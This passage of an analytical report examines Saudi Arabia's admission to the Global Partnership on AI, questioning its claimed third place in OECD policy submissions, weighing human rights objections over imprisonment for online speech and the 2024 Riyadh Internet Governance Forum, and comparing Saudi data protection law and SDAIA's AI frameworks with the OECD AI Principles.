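News outlets gave different accounts of what the kingdom was third in. The Saudi Gazette reported that it was the third country to join the observatory, while Alriyadh Daily called it third in a ranking that reflected its "outstanding efforts in AI regulation". Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks third in global AI policy review, behind US, UK* (2024) called the database a review, which implies that someone had compared the quality of the policies. Madhyamam Online's *Saudi Arabia secures third spot in global AI policy ranking*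 reported that Alghamdi credited the result to the kingdom's focus on regulation and ethics, which suggests that the ranking rewarded ethical policy.

The claim was much clearer by February 2026, when Okaz and Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Becomes First Arab Member of Global AI Partnership* both reported that Saudi Arabia was third in *contributions*, having submitted more than 60 policies. Only this version fits how the database works, because governments do not join the observatory in a numbered order. They appoint officials, known as national contact points, who fill in an online survey about their country's policies. By February 2023 the OECD had already received entries from 69 contributors, including the European Union.

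The OECD does not appear to have published the ranking. Its documentation for the toolkit describes the entries as voluntary submissions that its staff do not vet for effectiveness, and the toolkit does not grade or rank them. The third place is therefore probably based on a count of entries by country, most likely made by SDAIA.

It is also hard to confirm that the kingdom is still third. The database, now called the Policy Navigator, grew from just over 1,000 initiatives in January 2024 to more than 1,300 when the OECD relaunched it in 2025. The 2026 toolkit documentation gives a total of 2,297 from more than 80 jurisdictions, of which sixty entries would be less than 3%. The OECD's pages for Saudi Arabia and the United States do not show how many initiatives each country has in the database.

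Older figures are a reason for some caution about the claim of third place, which dates from 2024. *Countries Reporting the Most Initiatives to the OECD*, which drew on a study of 814 initiatives, lists 58 entries for the European Union and 55 for the United States in August 2022. Sixty would have put Saudi Arabia first at that time. If the leading contributors had kept the same share of the database as it grew, they would each have more than 150 entries now. That share may have fallen, since many of the new entries could come from smaller contributors, and the database was probably smaller when Alghamdi spoke in February 2026. Even so, the ranking could easily be out of date.

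A bigger problem is what counts as an entry. Some of the Saudi ones are clearly policies, such as the national data and AI strategy of 2020, a responsible AI policy and a set of principles for AI in the media. Others are projects or events:

- NusukAI, an assistant that gives pilgrims guidance and translation in more than 180 languages;
- a tool that collects news about medical device regulations for the Saudi Food and Drug Authority;
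- a student competition, which the national contact point added in August 2025 (OECD's *International AI Olympiad* (2025));
- a training programme for a million people, added two days later (OECD's *One Million Saudi in Artificial Intelligence* (2025));
- an event with discussions on AI in the Islamic world, which the OECD lists under its Arabic name.

This is all within the rules, and Saudi Arabia is not unusual. Recent entries on the OECD's site include a Canadian chatbot for tax questions and a Spanish system for finding undeclared buildings. The American entries include Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project by private companies. Because a law with strong enforcement counts for no more than a chatbot, a country can move up the list by reporting many small projects.

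The best independent study of the database found that entries were often hard to verify. Susan Aaronson of George Washington University examined those 814 initiatives from 62 countries. Governments had evaluated fewer than 1% of them, according to the university's *Analysis finds most countries are failing to report on*. Aaronson also found dead links, differences between what governments told the OECD and what they published on their own websites, and cases with no evidence that the government had acted. Those data are from 2022, and OECD analysts and national contact points now review the entries, but they do not assess whether a policy works.

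A government with 60 entries has officials who make the effort to report its projects, and other countries can read about those projects and borrow from them. GPAI's ministers want more of this information, so the Saudi contribution is useful to the partnership. The number of entries doesn't show whether Saudi Arabia enforces its rules, whether its people can challenge an AI system's decision, or whether its policies are better than those of a country with ten entries.

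The OECD has a separate project for comparing quality, the OECD.AI Index, which it describes as a way to measure trustworthy AI against the ten principles in the Recommendation, using quality indicators (OECD, 2025). *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) reproduces some of its scores for 38 countries. On policy environment, the United States scored 0.87 and France 0.71, against a median of 0.44. Such an index has weaknesses, since somebody must choose the indicators and their weights, but a good Saudi score would be far better evidence than the number of forms SDAIA has completed.

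## The human rights objection to Saudi membership

The case against Saudi membership starts from the commitment to human rights, fundamental freedoms and "our shared democratic values" in the founders' 2020 statement, which the UK government published. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy where nobody elects national officials, and its courts imprison people for what they write online. By admitting it, the other members suggest that it shares their values. This gives the kingdom credibility it has not earned and makes membership weaker evidence that any other country in the partnership holds those values.

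The Saudi press presented the accession as recognition of the kingdom's leadership, which supports the point about credibility. The claim that membership now means less is harder to support, because no government appears to have left GPAI or complained about the new member. Any damage would therefore be gradual, as outsiders stopped treating membership as a sign of good faith.

A defender of the accession could fairly reply that the founders were describing how to develop AI, and that none of GPAI's published conditions requires an elected government. This reply helps Saudi Arabia only a little, because the same sentence from the founders covers human rights and fundamental freedoms, and much of the Saudi record concerns online speech. According to the OECD, the ministers who welcomed the kingdom spoke only of "shared values", but the AI Principles still explicitly include democratic values.

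No human rights group, academic, legislator or member government appears to have made this argument against the accession in public, at least in English. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights has come closest. It fears that, without human rights checks, investment in Humain, a Saudi company building a large language model, will further restrict online debate and advocacy, but its complaint is about Humain, not GPAI. The lack of public objection is only weak evidence of approval, because GPAI is little known and the groups most likely to object have spent the past two years campaigning for prisoners and against the blocking of their own accounts.

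### The record on speech and imprisonment

Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia*, a chapter in the Washington research group's 2026 survey of political rights and civil liberties, gives the kingdom 9 points out of 100. The group gave it 25 in a chapter of the same name in its 2025 survey of internet freedom, with just over half of those points for how easily people can get online. Saudi Arabia scored zero out of six both on whether the state punishes people for their online activity and on whether its surveillance infringes their privacy.

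Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Saudi authorities released at least 44 prisoners, according to *Saudi Arabia*, Human Rights Watch's chapter on the events of 2025. One was Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds whom a court had sentenced to 34 years in 2022 for her tweets. But many others stayed in prison, and those released were not entirely free. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Saudi Arabia 2025* describes arbitrary travel bans on people who had recently left detention. ALQST, a Saudi rights group based in London, called its annual report *Still Not Free* because most of the released prisoners of conscience still face heavy restrictions (ALQST, 2026).

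Saudi authorities arrested Ahmed al-Doush, a British business analyst at Bank of America, at Riyadh airport on 31 August 2024 as he was returning home from a family trip. The charges concerned his use of social media. The Specialised Criminal Court, which handles terrorism cases, sentenced him to ten years in prison in May 2025. Judges cut the term to eight years the following month and to five in April 2026, according to Civicus Monitor's *Saudi Arabia Cracks Down on Online Critics* (2026). The UN's Working Group on Arbitrary Detention concluded that his detention had no basis in international law and called for his immediate release. He was still in prison at the end of June 2026.

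Saudi authorities arrested Manahel al-Otaibi, a fitness instructor, in 2022, and a court sentenced her to 11 years in prison in January 2024. Amnesty says the court punished her for her choice of clothes and for posts against male guardianship, the system that gives men legal authority over female relatives. The government says the court convicted her of "terrorist offences" unrelated to her posts or her freedom of expression, according to Eco-Business' *Cradle of freedom?*, a Thomson Reuters Foundation report. An appeal court upheld the sentence, and Human Rights Watch still listed her among the prisoners in its chapter on 2025.

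The government's denial in that case is specific, and the public record does not settle it. But it is harder to believe because the authorities so often bring terrorism charges against people who have published or posted online. In June 2025 they executed the journalist Turki al-Jasser for terrorism and treason. Freedom House traces the conviction to online publications about subjects such as Palestine and women's rights. In 2023 a court sentenced Muhammad al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over posts and YouTube activity. The two anonymous accounts in his case had ten followers in total, according to Amnesty's campaigner on Saudi Arabia. A court later reduced his sentence to 30 years.

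The restrictions continued after Saudi Arabia joined GPAI. In May 2026 the media regulator said it had questioned 49 citizens over 68 alleged violations on social media. Saudis had been complaining online that state-owned companies were hiring underqualified foreigners while citizens could not find work. The regulator cited public order, national security and the public interest, but did not explain how any particular post threatened them. Because the complaints were about jobs, it is hard to describe the policy as directed only at violent extremism.

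The authorities also reacted to the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026. Sanad's *Three people arrested and freedom of expression further restricted in Saudi Arabia* reports that Amnesty concluded Saudi Arabia had arrested at least three foreigners over posts about the war. The government had not announced any such arrests. Amnesty also found that in April the government had asked Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to restrict 144 accounts and pages.

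From 30 April 2026, Meta's restrictions stopped Facebook users in Saudi Arabia from seeing the pages of ALQST and the activist Yahya Assiri, who are among the government's best-known critics. Twelve organisations, including the digital rights group Access Now, protested in a joint letter on 20 May. They asked Meta to restore the accounts and publish the legal requests it had received and its own human rights assessments, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights. The platform X had received similar legal requests but had not complied by the date of the letter.

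Saudi officials seldom answer this criticism case by case. More often they point to reform, citing the end of the ban on women driving and the growing number of women in work. Freedom House accepts that some changes are real, including wider rights for women in divorce and custody cases, but adds that the guardianship system survives. On AI itself, Alghamdi called in September 2026 for governance that is "inclusive, accountable and people centered", according to Xinhua. None of this addresses the complaint about speech, because a government can widen women's rights at work and still imprison a woman who campaigns for more of them.

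### The dispute over the 2024 Internet Governance Forum

Critics objected loudly when the United Nations chose Riyadh to host the December 2024 Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual conference where governments, companies and campaigners discuss internet policy. That decision is the closest precedent for the GPAI accession, because in both cases an international body with declared commitments to human rights gave Saudi Arabia a prominent role.

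The campaign began in October 2023, when over 70 organisations asked the UN secretary-general to reverse the decision to hold the Internet Governance Forum in Saudi Arabia, but the UN kept the venue. Access Now and the Association for Progressive Communications, an internet rights network, argued that campaigners could not attend safely, so the forum would lose participants who gave it legitimacy (as reproduced in Scoop's *IGF In Saudi Arabia*).

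In September 2024, Amnesty International (2024) and other groups gave Riyadh "100 days" to show that it would ease its crackdown and told it to free everyone it held solely for online expression. Three days before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2024) and other organisations said in a joint statement that the government had still not done so. The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and rights groups, also criticised the UN, warning in its *GNI Statement* (2024) that the choice of host made the organisers seem to be "turning a blind eye" to Saudi abuses.

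The UN team replied that hosting the IGF "does not equal an endorsement of any country's policies" and that the forum should take its values to places where they face challenges. It said avoiding the region would have been a missed opportunity. Marwa Fatafta of Access Now instead called the choice of Riyadh a missed opportunity that "normalises" digital repression. The Saudi communications ministry did not answer the foundation's request for comment.

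Saudi Arabia opened the conference with a Riyadh AI Declaration, separate from the Riyadh Charter. It called for fair and accessible AI, a global digital identity system and protection from "unauthorised surveillance", which leaves out surveillance authorised by the state. In Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia calls for humanitarian AI after tightening screws on rights protesters*, Duaa Dhainy of the European Saudi Organisation for Human Rights asked how a government that spied on activists could propose such an agreement. The UN told the magazine that the secretary-general had no intention of backing the declaration. Saudi authorities declined to comment.

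On 18 December, Human Rights Watch and ALQST held a workshop on the UN's new cybercrime treaty at a Saudi-hosted UN forum. Lina al-Hathloul, ALQST's head of advocacy, spoke by video because she feared arrest. Her sister Loujain had spent three years in prison after campaigning for women's rights. Al-Hathloul said that Saudi Arabia used vague cybercrime and terrorism laws against peaceful critics. Outspoken critics of the crown prince rarely address gatherings in the country, according to AFP's *Activist tells Saudi-hosted UN forum of 'silencing' of dissent* (2024).

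The recording and transcript disappeared from the forum's channels the next day. Middle East Eye's *UN accused of censoring criticism of Saudi Arabia at flagship internet conference* reports the UN's changing explanations. On 20 December a spokesperson suggested the cause was routine work, such as correcting transcripts and trimming dead space from videos. Two days later, officials told Human Rights Watch that the session had broken a rule against personal attacks and that the organization could not appeal. In January the secretariat posted an edited version that omitted much of al-Hathloul's speech, as well as the names of prisoners for whom participants had held a moment of silence.

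UN staff also confiscated Amnesty's leaflets about al-Otaibi and a woman imprisoned in Angola. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Censors Criticism of Saudi Arabia at Internet Conference* (2025), UN officials told its researcher Joey Shea that the host government had complained about her and wanted them to revoke her badge, though she kept it. In another session, intruders streamed pornography into the video call after a speaker mentioned Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in 2018. Nobody has identified the intruders. The UN called the interruption "momentary", but a panellist said the organisers had to end the session.

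The extent of Riyadh's responsibility for the edits is disputed. The secretariat told Human Rights Watch that it does not take directions from host governments, but did not deny that the government had asked for Shea's removal. ALQST's *Online hacks and censorship taint UN Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh* (2024) reported that the secretariat had confirmed pressure to take down the recording. According to Context's *HRW condemns 'censorship' at UN internet forum in Riyadh*, the secretariat also pointed out that all participants had accepted the code of conduct when they registered. But the editors cut the Saudi examples and left in those from Latin America. A neutral rule about personal attacks does not explain that choice, so Saudi pressure probably influenced the edits.

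The comparison with GPAI holds only partly. The IGF's most urgent problem was the safety of people who had to enter Saudi Arabia, and GPAI membership creates no such danger unless the country hosts a GPAI meeting. But GPAI would find it harder than the UN did to deny that it was endorsing the Saudi government. The UN could say that it deals with every government without approving of any, whereas GPAI selects its members partly on human rights and so can hardly say that admission implies no judgement.

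### Would engagement achieve more than exclusion?

The best argument for admitting Saudi Arabia is that regular contact could change how it behaves. Events around the IGF give this some support. The releases began in the month of the conference. Salma al-Shehab, whose case campaigners publicised there, was free by February 2025. So was Asaad al-Ghamdi, the retired teacher's brother, who was named during the workshop's moment of silence.

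Still, the timing doesn't prove that the forum caused the releases. Saudi Arabia had also just secured the 2034 men's football World Cup, which brought further scrutiny, and the government may have had domestic reasons. Al-Otaibi, the subject of the confiscated leaflets, stayed in prison, and Saudi Arabia executed al-Jasser six months after the conference. If the IGF did help, it was most likely because campaigners named prisoners in front of an international audience, in remarks that the UN removed from its record.

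GPAI puts less of that kind of pressure on its members, because it does not hold public sessions on their human rights records. Other governments could raise a case privately, and private diplomacy sometimes works, but outsiders would have no way to tell whether anyone had tried. GPAI's members could also criticise the kingdom publicly while cooperating with it, as UNESCO has done. UNESCO's director-general condemned al-Jasser's execution in July 2025, and UNESCO held its AI ethics forum in Riyadh the following year.

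The UN never tried exclusion in this dispute, so exclusion has no better record. Refusing the application would have denied Riyadh some prestige and access to GPAI's meetings, which seems unlikely to make a government release its critics. The better reason for refusal is that it would have protected the meaning of membership, whatever its effect on Saudi conduct.

Another defence is that GPAI already includes governments with serious human rights problems. This is true, and Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, Freedom House's latest survey of internet freedom, gives several examples:

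- In Türkiye, the authorities routinely imprison people for online expression, especially criticism of President Erdoğan.
- India now requires social media platforms to remove content that officials flag within three hours, which leaves little time to check whether a request is justified.
- In Mexico, police in one state used a law on AI impersonation to arrest two online journalists over their reporting on a video that accused the governor of corruption.
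- In the United States, police in Tennessee jailed a man for 37 days for a Facebook meme about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk.

Anyone who objects to Saudi Arabia alone should explain why these cases are different. One difference is scale. Thirty-seven days in jail is a serious abuse, but al-Otaibi's sentence is 11 years, and the United States scored 73 out of 100 for internet freedom in 2026, against Saudi Arabia's 25 the year before. The other is that voters in all four countries can, at least in principle, remove their national leaders, while Saudi citizens cannot. Türkiye is the hardest to distinguish from Saudi Arabia because it imprisons people for much the same kind of speech.

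The comparison undermines any claim that GPAI's members all had clean human rights records before February 2026, but it does not justify admitting Saudi Arabia. If GPAI tolerates abuses by existing members, the consistent response could be to criticise them more. GPAI also has no published way to suspend a member, which is a good reason to be careful about whom it admits.

Supporters can also argue that AI standards should cover as many people as possible, including those under authoritarian governments. Saudi Arabia has about 36 million inhabitants, who arguably need protection from the misuse of AI more than most Danes or Canadians do. But the kingdom was already an adherent and would have remained one if GPAI had rejected it, so this argument supports letting it adhere but hardly supports making it a member.

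The members therefore had an option between full membership and isolation. They could have kept Saudi Arabia as an adherent, the status Egypt still has, continued the OECD's joint work with SDAIA on AI incidents, and asked for specific changes before admitting it, such as the release of people imprisoned for online speech. Riyadh might have lost interest and put its money and diplomacy into bodies that ask nothing about human rights, but that risk was probably modest given how much Saudi officials value OECD recognition. By admitting the kingdom without publicly requesting any changes, the members gave up their best opportunity to find out what it would do to join.

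## Whether Saudi law and practice match the OECD AI Principles

Saudi rules on AI resemble the OECD AI Principles fairly closely, but most of them are voluntary, and the main binding law has wide exceptions for the state. The match is best on technical safety, where the government and its critics want much the same thing, and worst where the government uses AI on its own population.

According to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, SDAIA's ethics principles closely mirror the OECD's on fairness, transparency, accountability and robustness. However, Saudi law does not formally incorporate the OECD principles, so a resident would be unlikely to win a case by showing that a ministry had ignored them. The same is probably true in many other countries, because the principles are not binding. In practice, people rely for protection on domestic law that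 they can enforce.

### Which Saudi rules are binding

Saudi Arabia appears to have had no general AI law in December 2026. Despite its name, the draft Global AI Hub Law concerns "data embassies", which would let foreign governments and companies store data in Saudi Arabia under their own countries' laws. The lawyer O'Connell pointed out in *KSA* that AI appears only in the draft's title. The kingdom's technology regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, opened a consultation on the draft in April 2025. CMS lists the law as a draft, and there is no sign that the government has enacted it since.

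The new Copyright Law does contain a binding rule on AI. Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Arabia new copyright law modernises KSA IP framework* describes an exception that lets developers copy works to build AI products, under conditions meant to protect the owners. The exception helps companies that train AI systems but does nothing for the people those systems affect.

| Instrument | Subject | Binding at the end of 2026? |
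|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Law | Personal data, including data in AI systems | Yes, with exceptions for public bodies |
| AI Ethics Principles | Seven principles, with checklists | No |
| Generative AI guidelines for the public | Privacy, bias, false content, human oversight | No |
| Generative AI guidelines for government | Limits on data, human review of outputs | Only where they repeat binding rules |
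| Deepfakes Guidelines | Consent, watermarks, detection | No |
| AI Adoption Framework | How organisations should prepare for AI | No |
| National AI Risk Management Framework | How to find, score and reduce risks | No |
| Responsible AI Policy | Bans, approvals and suspensions by level of risk | Not yet, apparently |
| Global AI Hub Law | Data embassies | No, still a draft |

SDAIA's voluntary guidelines probably influence Saudi ministries more than the table suggests, because the crown prince chairs SDAIA. The consultancy DGA Group, in its overview *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), also expects some of them to be followed by binding rules. But a person harmed by a ministry cannot enforce the guidelines in court.

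The Responsible AI Policy would change this most. SDAIA consulted on a draft from 3 April to 3 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation on draft Responsible Artificial* (2026) describes the draft's four levels of risk. Nobody could release a critical-risk system, and developers could release a high-risk system only after SDAIA had accepted their safety reports and test results. SDAIA would also publish a register of systems by risk level and could order suspensions. The policy would cover government bodies as well as companies, which would be an advance, but compliance would first become mandatory for large companies and organisations in high-risk sectors.

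Sources differ on the policy's status. In July, DGA Group listed it among the kingdom's new policies without calling it a draft. The OECD's database entry, *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), which an OECD analyst added on 8 September, classifies it as binding but also as "proposed or under development". The entry also lists early results, such as greater awareness of AI governance, which is odd for a policy still in development. Because the OECD's entry is later and more specific, the policy is best treated as a plan.

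### The Personal Data Protection Law

The Personal Data Protection Law is Saudi Arabia's most important binding rule for AI, because most AI systems that make decisions about people use personal data. A royal decree issued the law in September 2021, and another amended it in March 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Saudi Arabia*, it took effect on 14 September 2023, and organisations generally had until 14 September 2024 to comply.

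Article 4 of Saudi Arabia's *Personal Data Protection Law* (English text from the investment ministry, MISA, 2025) gives people the right to know why an organisation collects their data and on what legal basis. They can also see the data, obtain a readable copy, have mistakes corrected and ask the organisation to destroy data it no longer needs. Organisations normally need consent, and they must collect as little data as possible, assess the impact of products that process personal data and report breaches. The law also applies to foreign organisations that process the data of Saudi residents.

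Anyone who discloses sensitive data to harm someone or for personal gain can face two years in prison, a fine of SAR 3 million (about $800,000), or both. Other violations carry a warning or a fine of up to SAR 5 million (about $1.3 million), and the maximum doubles for repeat offenders.

At first it was hard to tell whether anyone enforced these rules. Saleh, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, found little public information about proceedings or fines, but more has since been published. SDAIA's committees issued 48 decisions confirming violations in 2025, some of them against organisations that had disclosed data without legal justification, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Personal Data Protection Law Committees to Impose Penalties on Confirmed Violations*. By March 2026, organisations in several sectors were receiving notices and facing investigations, according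 to Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026). Okaz reported more decisions later that year, including against organisations that had failed to appoint a data protection officer.

SDAIA is therefore enforcing the law, not just using it as a gesture to foreign investors. But it does not appear to have named the violators, so outsiders cannot tell how large the fines were or whether any of the 48 decisions concerned a public body.

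### Inclusive growth and well-being

SDAIA's ethics principles, like the OECD's first principle, include social and environmental benefits. In its risk framework, SDAIA tells organisations to consider inequality, job losses and carbon emissions, but they have no obligation to act on what they find.

The government has promoted AI. The cabinet named 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence, and companies operating in the kingdom have raised about $9.1 billion for AI, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia designates 2026 as the Year of AI*. SDAIA's draft AI-First Policy would make adoption a top priority for government bodies. CMS describes national standards for 16 data and AI occupations and for university courses, which should help Saudis get some of the new jobs.

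How widely people share the benefits is less clear. SDAIA publishes a National AI Index, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Launches 'National AI Index' to Measure Saudi Govt Readiness* describes it as a measure of how mature each agency's use of AI is. An agency could score well without improving life for patients or jobseekers. Some uses, such as the translation service for pilgrims, clearly benefit the public. The evidence on this principle is limited and does not show a clear failure to meet it.

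### Human rights, privacy and freedom of expression

Saudi Arabia falls furthest short of the second principle, which covers privacy, freedom of expression and human oversight. It does reasonably well only on human oversight.

On privacy, the data law treats public bodies as "controllers", the organisations responsible for personal data, so it does apply to them. But it gives them several exceptions:

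- A public body does not need consent to process data for security purposes or to satisfy judicial requirements.
- It can collect data from third parties, or reuse data for a new purpose, on grounds of security or the public interest.
- A company may hand over personal data when a public body requests it on the same grounds.
- A public body can restrict people's access to their own data for security purposes.

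Like most privacy laws, the Saudi law makes some allowance for national security, but it defines neither "security" nor "public interest", and Saudi authorities have used both ideas against people who complained online about jobs. Article 9 is more troubling because, read with Article 16, it requires controllers to refuse people access to their own data if access would harm the kingdom's reputation or affect its relations with another state. A ministry could therefore lawfully refuse to tell an activist what data it holds on her because the answer would embarrass the kingdom.

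The OECD's clause on expression covers both action against misinformation and respect for free expression. SDAIA has worked on the first through its Deepfakes Guidelines, which address fraud, impersonation and disinformation. The guidelines recommend obtaining consent and using watermarks, and much of their advice would be sensible in any country.

Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* lists SDAIA's seven ethics principles, none of which is about free expression. The closest is "humanity", under which developers should respect human rights and cultural values. Al Eqtisadiah gave a slightly different list in September 2026 that included respect for customs and beliefs. A developer could follow either version and still build a tool that finds and removes political criticism. This use is realistic because Saudi courts imprison people for such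 criticism.

Parts of the draft Responsible AI Policy could make matters worse. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) includes content moderation among its subjects. Developers would also have to watermark all AI output to make it traceable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation on draft Responsible AI* (2026). A watermark that identified only the AI tool would help people spot fakes, but one that led back to a user's account would make it riskier to post a satirical video anonymously.

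SDAIA does better on human oversight. Under its generative AI guidelines for government, a person should review every output. Al Eqtisadiah reported that in September 2026 Alghamdi warned against giving influential decisions to AI systems without enough supervision. He said the aim was to preserve the human role without slowing innovation, which is very close to the OECD's position. But human review protects people's rights only if the reviewer's instructions respect those rights. Censors who check each post that software flags, for example, are exercising human oversight but still restricting speech.

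### Transparency and the ability to challenge a decision

Saudi law only partly meets the OECD's third principle. Organisations must publish a privacy policy and tell people why they are collecting data. SDAIA's guidelines recommend labels on synthetic content, and the draft policy would require developers to include features that explain a model's output to users.

Challenging an automated decision is harder, because Article 4 of the data law contains no right to an explanation or to have a person reconsider the decision. If an agency's software wrongly rejects a woman's application for a benefit, she can demand the correction of inaccurate data, complain to SDAIA, or ask a court for compensation if the agency violated the law. These remedies work if the agency had her income wrong, but she has much less to rely on if the software drew a bad conclusion from correct data.

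The draft policy might help, because an AI system's decisions are easier to dispute if they can be explained. But the person affected would also need a right to see the explanation and somewhere to dispute the decision, and summaries of the draft mention neither.

### Robustness, security and safety

Saudi practice comes closest to the OECD's standard in managing AI risk. The main tool is the National AI Risk Management Framework, which Gowling WLG dates to April 2026. SDAIA launched it publicly on 14 July, according to Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026). It is for both government agencies and companies.

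In the framework's five phases, an organisation describes its system and the uses it allows, identifies the risks, scores them, decides how to treat them and monitors the results. The broad list of risks includes unequal treatment of different groups, loss of human control and deliberate misuse for spying. Organisations repeat the process as the system changes, in line with the OECD's request for risk management throughout a system's life.

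The scoring works by multiplication:

Risk = likelihood × impact

Each factor runs from 1 to 4. Likelihood is 1 if the yearly chance of harm is below 1%, 2 for 1–10%, 3 for 10–50% and 4 for anything higher. The most severe impact, "catastrophic", includes threats to public safety and the loss of basic rights. A combined score of 1 or 2 is low risk, 3 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high and 16 catastrophic.

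This method is common, but it is known to treat very different risks as equal. A system with a 0.5% yearly chance of taking away people's basic rights scores 4 (1 × 4), a medium risk, and so does one that is almost certain to cause a trivial harm (4 × 1). A 30% chance of a catastrophe scores 12, which is only "high". The organisation also chooses the scores itself, so a careless agency could use the method to approve almost anything, though a careful one could manage its risks well with it.

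Other rules support the framework. CMS reports that the National Cybersecurity Authority enforces security controls that apply to AI systems in the organisations it regulates. SDAIA's proposed power to suspend dangerous systems would also fit the OECD's clause on overriding or retiring them. Local testing matters too, because imported AI models often need adjusting to Saudi traffic patterns and driving behaviour, as Hussain (2026) noted in *Saudi Arabia’s AI ambitions put human oversight in focus*.

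### Accountability and SDAIA's several roles

In Saudi Arabia, the accountability that the fifth principle requires often means answering to SDAIA, which has a stake in many of the systems concerned. A cabinet resolution of December 2019 made it the main authority on data and AI, and its roles have multiplied since:

- It promotes AI, leads the national strategy and drafted the AI-First Policy.
- It operates government data systems through its National Information Center, and it developed Tawakkalna, an app that gives residents access to official documents and services.
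- It wrote the Data Monetization Policy of June 2026, under which public bodies can earn money from licensed data products, though not from selling raw data.
- It supervises data protection.
- Under the draft Responsible AI Policy, it would also decide which high-risk AI systems may operate.

The arrangement has advantages. SDAIA has technical staff that a small privacy regulator might struggle to hire, and companies have one main authority to deal with. Specialist regulators in finance, health and aviation also have a say over AI in their own fields.

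The data law gives SDAIA's president extensive control over enforcement. He appoints the committees that examine violations, issues their rules and sets their members' pay, and he or his delegate must approve each decision. Anyone a committee penalises can appeal to a court, which is a real check on this control. But the appeal does not help people whose complaints SDAIA has dismissed. Their main option is to sue for compensation.

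The conflict is sharpest when SDAIA itself handles personal data. Organisations report data breaches to SDAIA, according to the OECD's entry on the *Personal Data Breach Incidents Procedural Guide* (2025), so SDAIA would report a breach in its own systems to itself. Its president would then have to approve any finding against SDAIA.

The committees probably cannot fine a public body. The English text of Article 36 allows fines on persons with a "special natural or legal capacity", and "special" is probably a poor translation of an Arabic word that also means "private". Article 39 supports this reading, since it leaves public bodies to discipline their own employees. If so, a company that misuses facial images risks a fine of SAR 5 million, while a ministry that does the same risks an internal reprimand for an official and perhaps a claim for compensation.

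The government has considered moving data supervision from SDAIA to the National Data Management Office, but this would make little difference because the office is part of SDAIA. According to Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties*, SDAIA was to be the supervisor for two years, after which the office might take over. SDAIA's committees were still issuing decisions in 2026.

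ICAIRE, the UNESCO-backed ethics centre in Riyadh, is not an obvious check on SDAIA either. The cabinet approved the centre's statute in August 2026, and Alghamdi said SDAIA was working closely with it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026). The following month, Al Eqtisadiah identified the centre's acting director-general as Majid Al-Shehri, apparently the same man who spoke for SDAIA at the launch of ICESCO's AI index.

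The OECD AI Principles do not explicitly require an independent regulator, so SDAIA's position does not by itself breach them. But it means that when SDAIA reports that a Saudi system is safe and fair, usually nobody else in the kingdom has both the power and the independence to check.

### Camera analysis at the Hajj

The annual pilgrimage to Mecca is a useful test of Saudi practice against the OECD principles because the state has a good reason to use AI there. More than a million people move between the same few sites within days. In 2015, a crush at Mina killed at least 769 pilgrims according to the official count and more than 2,000 according to the Associated Press.

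SDAIA and the Interior Ministry use the Baseer platform to help prevent another such disaster. Its software analyses live video from the holy sites to estimate how many people are in each area and how they are moving. When an area becomes too crowded, the software alerts the control room, where officials can close a route or redirect people. SDAIA presents the platform as a way to keep pilgrims safe and move them more smoothly, which is quite believable, since a computer can monitor hundreds of camera feeds at once and a warning even a few minutes earlier could save lives.

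Cameras can count pilgrims without identifying them, but the same footage can be used for facial recognition. Pilgrims include people whom the Saudi authorities or their own governments might want to find, so the safeguards need to cover uses of the footage other than counting.

The data law applies to footage of pilgrims, because it treats video of an individual as personal data. It also treats biometric data as sensitive if the data identifies someone. If the purpose is security, the operators do not need a pilgrim's consent. They can withhold the identity of whoever collects the footage and limit the pilgrim's access to it. They can also reuse the footage for another security purpose, so the law would allow police to search crowd-safety footage for a wanted dissident.

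The law has no general security exception to its rules on collecting only necessary data, assessing the impact of a service and destroying data after use, although another legal basis can justify keeping data longer. If the operators follow these rules strictly, the harm to privacy from counting crowds could be small.

Under SDAIA's risk framework, using the cameras to track pilgrims secretly would be "harmful use", and the loss of basic rights would make its impact catastrophic, scored as 4. The overall rating then depends on how likely the operators think such tracking is, even though they are the people who could misuse the cameras. If they put the chance below 1% a year, the overall score is 4 and the risk is medium. If they put it at 5%, the score is 8 and the risk is high.

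The operators do not appear to have published that estimate, which would let independent readers check it. The worked example in the framework's appendix is much lower-stakes. According to Gowling WLG, it concerns a government agency whose staff use a language model to draft memos and reports, with no sensitive data and a person reviewing every output. SDAIA assesses eight risks in detail and rates them all medium. The example shows that the method can produce a clear public account of a system, but an equally detailed account of the Hajj cameras would be far more useful.

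For now, outsiders can read the law and SDAIA's descriptions of the platform, but they cannot readily find out how often its crowd analysis is wrong, how long footage is kept, which agencies receive it or whether facial recognition is used on it. The kingdom's *Freedom of Information Regulations* (2025), for which SDAIA is responsible, let individuals request only "unprotected" public data, so a request for the rules on security footage would probably fail.

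### Outside assessments

In December 2024, UNESCO published a readiness assessment of Saudi Arabia. These assessments examine a country's laws, society, economy, education and technology to find what it still needs to carry out UNESCO's own recommendation on AI ethics. Governments take part in the work, and there is no pass or fail. Saudi Arabia deserves some credit for completing one, as many countries have not. But the assessment did not test compliance with the OECD principles, and it came before the risk framework, the draft Responsible AI Policy and the 48 data protection decisions.

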